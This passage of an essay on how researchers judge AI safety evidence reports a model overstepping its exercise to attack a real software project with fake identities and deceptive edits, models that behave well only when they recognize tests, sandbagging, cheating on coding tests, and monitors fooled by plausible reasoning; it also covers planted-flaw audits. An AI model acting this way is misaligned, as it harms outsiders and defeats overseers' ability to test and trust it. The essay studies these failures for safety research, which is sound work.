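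The argument is strongest for the safety of more capable models. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can safely put an advanced system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about the advanced system. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, call this a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Developers trying to make a model more capable have an easier job, because they can change the training, check the score on a benchmark and try again.

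### Missing failures and recognized tests

Researchers can learn only from misbehavior that someone has noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of model activity. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in those transcripts.

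Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test, because a method that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6 percent of the time.

Searching more transcripts doesn't help if a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 20 percent of the situations it takes to be real and in none that it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 95 percent of tests, the rate that testers see is

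(1 − 0.95) × 0.20 = 0.01

A model that misbehaves 1 percent of the time everywhere would produce the same result. The testers' experience is a good guide to how this model will behave, but a terrible guide to the first one. More tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in the 1 percent figure but wouldn't show which model they have.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests of whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage safety research. The tests found no sabotage, but AISI acknowledges a related problem, which is that a model might attempt sabotage only when it is highly confident of not being caught.

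A test's starting point can also change its result. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes AISI's later tests of a stronger model, Mythos Preview. In ordinary tests, the model did not begin sabotaging research on its own. When testers started it partway along a path toward sabotage, it continued at twice the rate of earlier models and often tried to disguise what it was doing. Someone who had seen only the ordinary tests would have had no reason for concern.

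Developers can measure how often models recognize tests, but the effect on behavior is harder to measure. Anthropic looks for signs inside a model that it is treating a situation as a test and that this has shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a good objection, because nobody can predict a model's behavior in use from its behavior in tests without some idea of that effect.

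### Decisions that allow no second try

In most fields people can correct a bad judgment after seeing its results. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people would have to judge the most dangerous AI systems correctly the first time. If a company releases one because of an overly optimistic safety assessment, the harm could be catastrophic before anyone finds the error.

Companies release many models, so in one sense they get practice. But a long run of releases without a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each release carried a 9.5 percent risk of catastrophe, there would still be a 5 percent chance of 30 safe releases in a row. This calculation assumes the releases are alike, but newer models tend to be more capable. The people making the decisions will feel more experienced after each release, even if none of the outcomes taught them how to recognize a dangerous model.

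Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience of this kind as evidence about safety. It says that experience with Anthropic's earlier models suggests that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is unlikely in the models it covers, but lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Three other arguments rest on experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, on how Anthropic trained these models, and on its alignment tests. Anthropic rates the problem as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of the four grounds and "very unlikely" overall.

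Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they wouldn't all fail together. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a model is not *scheming* (pursuing a hidden objective) but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model is as likely as not to be scheming, that an honest model would pass every test, and that a scheming one would pass each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model will pass all ten only about once in 1,000 tries, so the chance that a model with ten passes is scheming is about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the tests share a flaw which lets a scheming model pass them all. The chance that the model is scheming rises to

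(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰) / (1 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.09

Ten more tests with the same possible flaw would hardly change this figure, but twenty good results would probably feel much more convincing to a reader than ten.

### The attack on a real software project

In July 2026 AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to find protected data in a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was the model in 43 of the runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one Mythos 5 agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The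 maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine Mythos 5 runs in which the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the model to have engaged in severe overreach and dishonesty.

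In its record of the work, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas". This suggests an innocent explanation, that the model thought they were characters in the exercise. The explanation is simple and consistent, and most of the exercise was simulated. In August, AISI wrote that it could not yet be certain what the model had believed and that its analysis so far gave "a mixed picture".

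AISI then tested the explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When a model works on a long task, it periodically replaces the full record of its work with a summary. AISI produced such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, adding facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A separate tool made up realistic responses to its actions, so the model could not reach anyone.

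If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake, learning the truth should have stopped it. It kept attacking in every sample, even when the summary contained 16 such additions. But when the investigators asked it directly, it needed only about four additions to answer, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

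These results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the innocent explanation, but they don't establish what was happening instead. The edited summary contradicted itself. Each replay also began with the attack already under way, so the model may have been continuing a plan it would not have started. An explicit instruction stopped the model much more often than the facts had, which suggests that it could take account of new information in some forms.

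The investigators explain this as "motivated reasoning", in which the model uses any argument that lets it continue its task. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use Claude have such files too. The team listed 15 clearly invalid arguments, all favoring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and counted how often several models used them. Mythos 5 used them more often than any of the others, including less capable models from the same company.

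That one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks. The investigators knew that the maintainer was real, so they may have been quicker to notice bad arguments for the wrong answer than for the right one. A fairer test would include cases in which the person was simulated and the model had an incentive to reach the opposite conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues describe their evidence about causes as relatively indirect, partly because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

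They also checked whether the attack was a one-off by putting eight models through 100 simulated exercises, each starting from a summary of earlier failed attempts rather than from an attack in progress.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
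| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but their stated reasons suggest that their successors might behave differently from each other. If GPT-5.5 held back mainly because the attack was difficult, a more capable model with the same tendencies might carry it out. However, these reasons come from the models' written reasoning, and the team had trouble classifying some of them.

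GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs the model stated, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that in tests before its public release, GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues note that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the model believed the results were real, but a model that correctly believes nobody can get hurt is different from one that doesn't care whether anyone does.

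Nobody seems to have recorded what researchers thought when they first read the July transcript, so we can't judge from this case how accurate their intuitions were. But a wrong explanation could have been convincing, because the model's own words supported it and a reader would have had little reason to look further.

Some cases may stay unexplained even after careful work. Suppose an agent took a routine instruction as permission to weaken its developer's safety monitoring, then falsely denied it. Researchers might guess that the agent was only trying too hard to finish its task. If further experiments neither supported that guess nor ruled it out, the researchers should record the case as unexplained rather than accept the innocent explanation. The Israeli general who forced down the lost Libyan airliner made the opposite mistake when he took his failure to think of an innocent explanation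 as a sign that there wasn't one.

### What carries over from familiar cases

Fire commanders might object to the skeptical argument, because no two fires are identical either. The captain who ordered his men out had never fought a fire in that house. He could still use his experience because he had seen hundreds of fires of the same general kind.

The July attack also looks less new when described in general terms. It was a case of a model breaking the rules when a task was very hard, and such cases are common, even though no one has prior cases of a model inventing people to pressure a real programmer. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without going beyond the intended scope. A researcher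 who knew about the cheating might have expected trouble, although Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

So the second premise of the skeptical argument is often false if we describe the evidence broadly enough. But it is hard to choose a description under which the old cases are a good guide to the new one. "House fire" was a good category until furniture changed, and officers who used it afterwards could be badly wrong about how much time they had. AISI made a similar mistake. It judged open internet access an acceptable risk when it tested earlier generations of models, and by its own account did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

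Physics gives us some independent reason to expect one wooden floor to burn like another. Researchers know much less about which features of a model stay the same when its developer changes the training. Until they know more, the best evidence that a broad category works is that people who use it predict new cases correctly.

Skills from other fields can also carry over. The maintainer refused Mythos 5's code, and a member of the public suspected it and opened it in a secure environment. Neither needed to know anything about AI alignment. Malicious code works the same way whoever writes it, so what people have learned from human attackers is useful against an AI attacker.

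This seems to me the best kind of reply to the skeptic, but it covers only part of what researchers need to know.

A security engineer who is excellent at recognizing attacks may have no more insight than anyone else into why a model launched one or whether its successor will. We are also more likely to hear about attacks that someone caught, and AISI thinks the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

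The July attack also complicates Bowkis and colleagues' claim that alignment lacks safe feedback loops, because a model misbehaved in the real world, did no known harm and gave researchers a case to study. Small failures like this may teach people a good deal about current models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehavior in these models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to write down their intentions or deceive clumsily. They worry about later systems that do neither, and experience with clumsy deception could even make people overconfident about those systems.

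### Noticing something odd and guessing why

A person can notice an anomaly without having seen one like it before. The fire captain had no memory of a hidden basement fire, only a sense of how an ordinary fire behaves. Researchers who have read thousands of transcripts may likewise notice unfamiliar anomalies.

AISI found the July attack when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network used to hide where internet traffic comes from. Staff began looking at the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Like the captain, they could act before they understood the cause, because stopping was safe whatever the cause.

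But the absence of an odd feeling is much less informative. A model that hides its misbehavior well will produce ordinary-looking transcripts, and the agent might have gone unnoticed for longer if it had not used Tor. What counts as ordinary also changes with each generation of models, so a veteran's sense of what is normal may be out of date, and a newcomer may have learned to accept behavior that would once have caused alarm.

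Untrained hunches can also be useful as hypotheses, which only have to be testable. The idea that Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for characters did poorly in the replays, but it helped the investigators decide which facts to change. A favorite idea can also limit the search, however. Chess players who had seen the smothered mate kept looking at the squares that mattered for it, and researchers with one good explanation of a model's behavior may keep designing experiments about that explanation.

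### AI judges

AI systems can practice on far more cases than any person can. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's search. A person reading one a minute around the clock would need more than 17 years to get through them. If valid cues are weak or rare, an AI judge has a much better chance of finding them than a person does.

But practice requires seeing outcomes as well as cases. An AI judge that learns from people's verdicts will learn to agree with people, even where they are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training toward human approval could even make errors harder to spot, because the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers don't catch. AI judges may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an AI researcher gives a test for scheming a file name that includes the word "scheming", which reveals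 the test's purpose to the model being tested.

They consider training AI systems to predict the results of existing honesty tests instead, because those results are known. But the systems would then learn what happens in honesty tests, and if the tests don't measure honesty well, the systems won't either.

A plausible justification can also mislead an AI judge. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's automated monitor would probably not have flagged the behavior, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A human reader might have made the same mistake, but if a company relies on one AI judge for millions of transcripts, the judge will repeat the mistake whenever the same kind of excuse appears.

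### When researchers disagree

Expert disagreement sets a limit on how accurate the experts can be. If two people answer the same yes-or-no question differently, exactly one of them is right. So if they disagree in a share *d* of cases, their average accuracy can't exceed

1 − *d*/2

The safety researchers who rated proposals for Baig and colleagues initially disagreed on 47 percent of the pairs. Their average accuracy was therefore at most about 77 percent, even if they were right whenever they agreed.

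This limit applies only if each question has a correct answer. Two researchers can disagree without either making an error if the proposals they are comparing are equally promising, or if they want different things from a safety project. They may also disagree because they have different evidence, in which case the disagreement may reveal something that one of them has missed.

The two investigations of Mythos 5 show how hard it can be to tell what a disagreement is about. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize tests. AISI's position is more cautious than this suggests, since Järviniemi and colleagues write that greater awareness of being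 tested could explain the improvement and that they can't confidently credit better alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

Even the size of the improvement depends on the test. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code 0.3 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for Mythos 5. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for its predecessor. Both results can be correct, because the scenarios and the definitions of harm differed. But someone who had seen only AISI's figures would probably feel much more comfortable about Mythos 5.1 than someone who had seen only Anthropic's.

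Agreement wouldn't settle such questions either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that 19th-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a substance thought to carry light waves, without good evidence that it existed. Physicists gave it up after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

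## Practice with known answers, and what to use where intuition is untrained

Researchers can practice on cases where someone already knows the answer, even though they can't settle what a new piece of evidence means by agreeing about it. Hogarth and colleagues recommend building kind environments, so that people learn from cases that match the ones they will later judge.

### Watching outcomes unfold

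Suppose that 15 percent of people have a disease and that a test for it is right 80 percent of the time. Of 100 people, 15 are sick and 12 of them test positive, but so do 17 of the 85 healthy people. The chance that someone with a positive result is sick is therefore 12/29, or 41 percent, though many people, including doctors, say it is 80 percent.

Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, let people watch simulated outcomes one at a time. For the disease problem, a person might see a series of patients who tested positive and learn whether each was sick. Participants whose knowledge of statistics varied widely answered seven well-known probability puzzles with and without this experience. After watching the outcomes, even those who knew no statistics answered accurately. A second experiment, in which people used a statistical analysis to make investment decisions,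 had a similar result.

Practice with feedback doesn't always work so well. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020), in *Mental Models and Learning*, gave people 200 rounds of the disease problem, reworded as a test of whether a project would succeed, and told them after each round whether it had. One group knew the 15 and 80 percent figures from the start, and the other had to learn from the outcomes alone.

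| | Average estimate after a positive test |
|---|---|
| Knew the figures, round 1 | 65% |
| Knew the figures, round 200 | Just under 55% |
| Didn't know the figures, round 200 | 45% |
| Correct answer | 41% |

The group with less information ended up closer to the truth. People who began with the tempting wrong answer responded less to the outcomes and remembered them less accurately, apparently because they thought they already knew the answer. When Esponda and colleagues then showed everyone a table summarizing the outcomes they had seen, the gap between the groups disappeared. The lesson carried over only partly to a new problem.

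Trainers should probably show people cases before offering a theory, and give them running totals instead of relying on their memories. A researcher who already favors one explanation for why models misbehave may learn little from reading another hundred transcripts.

Simulation also requires knowing the true probabilities. Nobody knows how often a model that behaves well in tests will misbehave in use, so a simulation of that problem would only reflect its designer's guess. People would probably still trust it, since Hogarth and Soyer's participants were confident in their answers.

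### Comparing choices with experts'

Gary Klein and his colleagues use a training method called ShadowBox for judgments that can't be reduced to a probability. Trainees read a scenario that stops at several points, where they rank the options and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options, and why. The experts have to answer only once, so many trainees can learn from them, even about situations that rarely occur.

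*Cognitive skills training* (Klein, Borders and colleagues, 2018) describes lessons from several such projects. In one, Marines and soldiers were trained to try to leave civilians more trusting at the end of an encounter than at the start. The aim was to change what trainees pay attention to, as well as which option they choose.

A trainee's score measures agreement with the panel, not accuracy. A panel of fire officers in 1985 might well have taught trainees the myth that water from outside drives a fire deeper into a house, and the trainees who learned it best would have scored highest. The method is even less promising where experts disagree, as safety researchers did about research proposals. It would work better with scenarios from past cases with known outcomes, because trainees could then check the experts' answers as well as their own.

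### Finding flaws that someone planted

AI researchers can create cases with known answers by training a model to have a particular flaw. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. Investigators who don't know the flaw then try to find it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting its training process, and to conceal this. Three of four human teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also cites an exercise in which investigators tried to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability. The investigators found that questioning the models was not enough.

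Three successes out of four are encouraging, but all the teams studied the same model. People also can't repeat an exercise once they have heard the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 models and used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, in place of human teams. Each model had one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained each behavior into the models in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to admit the behavior, because many had done so when asked.

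The investigator questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. It could always use ordinary chat, and in most runs it had one extra tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
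| Summaries of standard automated audits | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity, meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The "honesty" tool did harm because models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

One model was biased against regulating AI but showed it only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator found the bias in one of 16 attempts. When it also had a tool for reading the model's internal activity, it succeeded in eight of 16. The tool revealed themes such as AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. A person who did the same and then learned the answer would know that such faint cues can be worth following.

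Investigators can also have a good cue and fail to use it. Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The same tool found activity related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating. Herbert Simon held that a cue helps only if it calls up something in memory, so someone who had already seen a few cheating models might have recognized this one.

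*AuditBench* compares tools and doesn't measure whether anyone improves with practice. Human trainees would need a different scoring method, because allowing ten guesses gives them no reason to find out how often their best guess is right. Every model in the set has a planted flaw, so trainees would never learn how often they suspect a sound model. Adding models without planted flaws would help, but the original model has quirks of its own, and a trainee who correctly identified one could be marked wrong.

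### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

Skill learned on models with planted flaws may not carry over to models with flaws that nobody intended. Even among planted flaws, success rates in *AuditBench* varied widely. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 percent of the time when models had learned a behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but only 22.2 percent of the time when they had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. For this harder group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone.

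In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the planting method more directly. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted each method so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read the models' internal activity still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others.

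Researchers plant most flaws by giving a finished model extra training. Szablewski and colleagues also tried a more realistic method, mixing the flaw into data from the model's original training, and this often made it harder to find. Flaws were generally harder still to find in models that learned them by imitating another model's answers. If real flaws are more like these, success on the usual model organisms makes the tools look better than they are.

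But planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that the extra training often damages a model in other ways. For example, some models trained to answer only "yes" or "no" gave no reasons even when asked to explain a decision. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, one common tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). So investigators can't assume real flaws will always be harder to find than planted ones.

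Wang and colleagues propose checking that a model organism shows the flaw, keeps its general abilities and otherwise resembles the original. In one check, an AI judge reads reasoning from both models and guesses which wrote it, and 50 percent accuracy means that it can't tell them apart. The researchers also reduce the damage by averaging the two models' internal numbers, or *weights*:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × flawed model's weights

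A *q* of 1 leaves the flawed model unchanged, and a *q* of 0 restores the original. The aim is a value in between that keeps the flaw but undoes much of the damage. These checks can reject a bad imitation, but a model can pass them all and still have a flaw unlike any that arises by accident.

Researchers could measure part of the gap by training investigators on flaws planted by one method and testing them on flaws planted by another. They would need an untrained comparison group, because one set of flaws may be harder to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trained investigators find 60 percent of the first kind and untrained ones find 40 percent, but both groups find 30 percent of the second kind. The training would then have taught investigators to recognize traces of the first method, but nothing that helped them find flaws planted by the second.

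A harder test would use flaws that surprised the people who trained the model. GPT-4o's broad misalignment after training on insecure code would have been a good case before it became widely known. Such cases are rare, and investigators who have already read about them can't be fairly tested on them.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a way to look for unplanned misbehavior. An AI auditor takes a record of a real, harmless coding session and continues it for several turns with the model under study. This avoids the contrived details that can reveal that an invented scenario is a test. But nobody knows beforehand whether the model will misbehave, so these audits lack the known answers that make planted flaws useful for practice.

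### Imagining that the hunch was wrong

People may have to decide before they have had suitable practice. One quick check is Klein's *premortem*, in which they imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why.

*The premortem* describes a 2010 experiment in which Beth Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence in it about twice as much as either listing its pros and cons or listing only its cons. After the students thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. These results concern only confidence, and a technique that made people doubt good and bad plans equally would produce the same drop.

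*The premortem* also quotes a claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. That figure deserves caution because there is usually no way to tell which reasons for an imaginary failure are correct.

The technique works on explanations as well as plans. A researcher who thought that Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for characters could imagine learning next month that this was false, and ask what had really happened. One possible answer is that the model would have attacked even if it had known the people were real. AISI's replays tested this possibility.

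A premortem takes little time. In *Improving Planning*, a 2017 master's thesis, 52 Army cadets used one in half of their six time-limited field exercises. But a premortem can't produce a cause that nobody present can imagine. It might have helped the lieutenant at the overpass foresee that the ladder belt would slip, but it would not necessarily have reminded him of the rope.

### Keeping score and combining judgments

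Written predictions show over time whose hunches deserve weight. Each prediction needs a probability, a date and an outcome that two people would score the same way. People should also make predictions about ordinary experiments, or their record will consist mostly of surprises.

It takes many predictions to tell skill from luck. Someone who guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions has about a 2 percent chance of getting at least 15 right. A researcher who is right 70 percent of the time will reach 15 only 42 percent of the time, so 20 predictions will often fail to show skill. With 50 predictions, the same researcher has an 86 percent chance of getting at least 32 right, compared with about 3 percent for a guesser.

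Practice with known answers works much better for predicting the results of experiments than for explaining why a model acted as it did. A good record of predicting results is only weak evidence that someone can explain a model's behavior.

If several people are available, averaging their estimates helps immediately, as it did for Goldberg's clinicians. Suppose that *n* people estimate how often a model will cheat, that each person's typical error is *s*, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of *c*. The typical error of their average is

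*s* × √(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*)

If one person's typical error (*s*) is 20 percentage points and people's errors are independent, averaging five people's estimates reduces the error to about 9 points. If the correlation between their errors (*c*) is 0.5, averaging five estimates reduces it only to about 15 points, and averaging a hundred still leaves it above 14.

People should write down their estimates before anyone speaks, so that one person's mistake doesn't spread the way the "F-14" label did aboard the *Vincennes*. Separate estimates don't help when everyone has learned the same wrong idea, as the AI experts who favored complicated methods may have.

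### Deciding in advance, or waiting

A team can also agree on a rule while it is calm, such as postponing a release if the model deceives a tester and nobody can explain why. Applying a rule, like applying a formula, means similar cases are treated alike, and it makes a convenient excuse harder to accept the night before a launch.

The costs of the two possible mistakes suggest where to set the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *a* the cost of a needless delay, and *b* the cost of releasing a dangerous model. If a delay would prevent the harm, it is the cheaper choice on average when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*a*, or

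*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If a needless delay costs $1 million and a dangerous release costs $99 million, the team should wait whenever *p*, the probability that the release is dangerous, is above 1 percent. The decision is the same at 5 percent as at 50, so the team doesn't need good intuition about which is closer to the truth.

Such a low threshold will cause many needless delays, and people may look for ways around the rule. If the possible harm is enormous, the formula favors waiting at almost any probability and is little help in deciding when to stop. A rule also covers only what its writers thought of, and it can become outdated, as happened with AISI's acceptance of open internet access in its tests.

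Waiting is useful if the situation won't get worse in the meantime and new information will come in. A fire commander can seldom wait. A company with a finished model often can, but a week without another experiment may make people more confident without teaching them anything. As in chess, extra time will probably help most when people have something concrete to work through, such as a specific explanation to test.

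Calling in outsiders helps if they know something the research team doesn't, as a security engineer may about malicious code. If the kind of behavior is new, there may be nobody with experience of it, and it can be hard to tell a confident outsider from a competent one, as at the pumping station. The team can at least ask an outside expert for a record of predictions on similar questions, and give the advice less weight if there isn't one.
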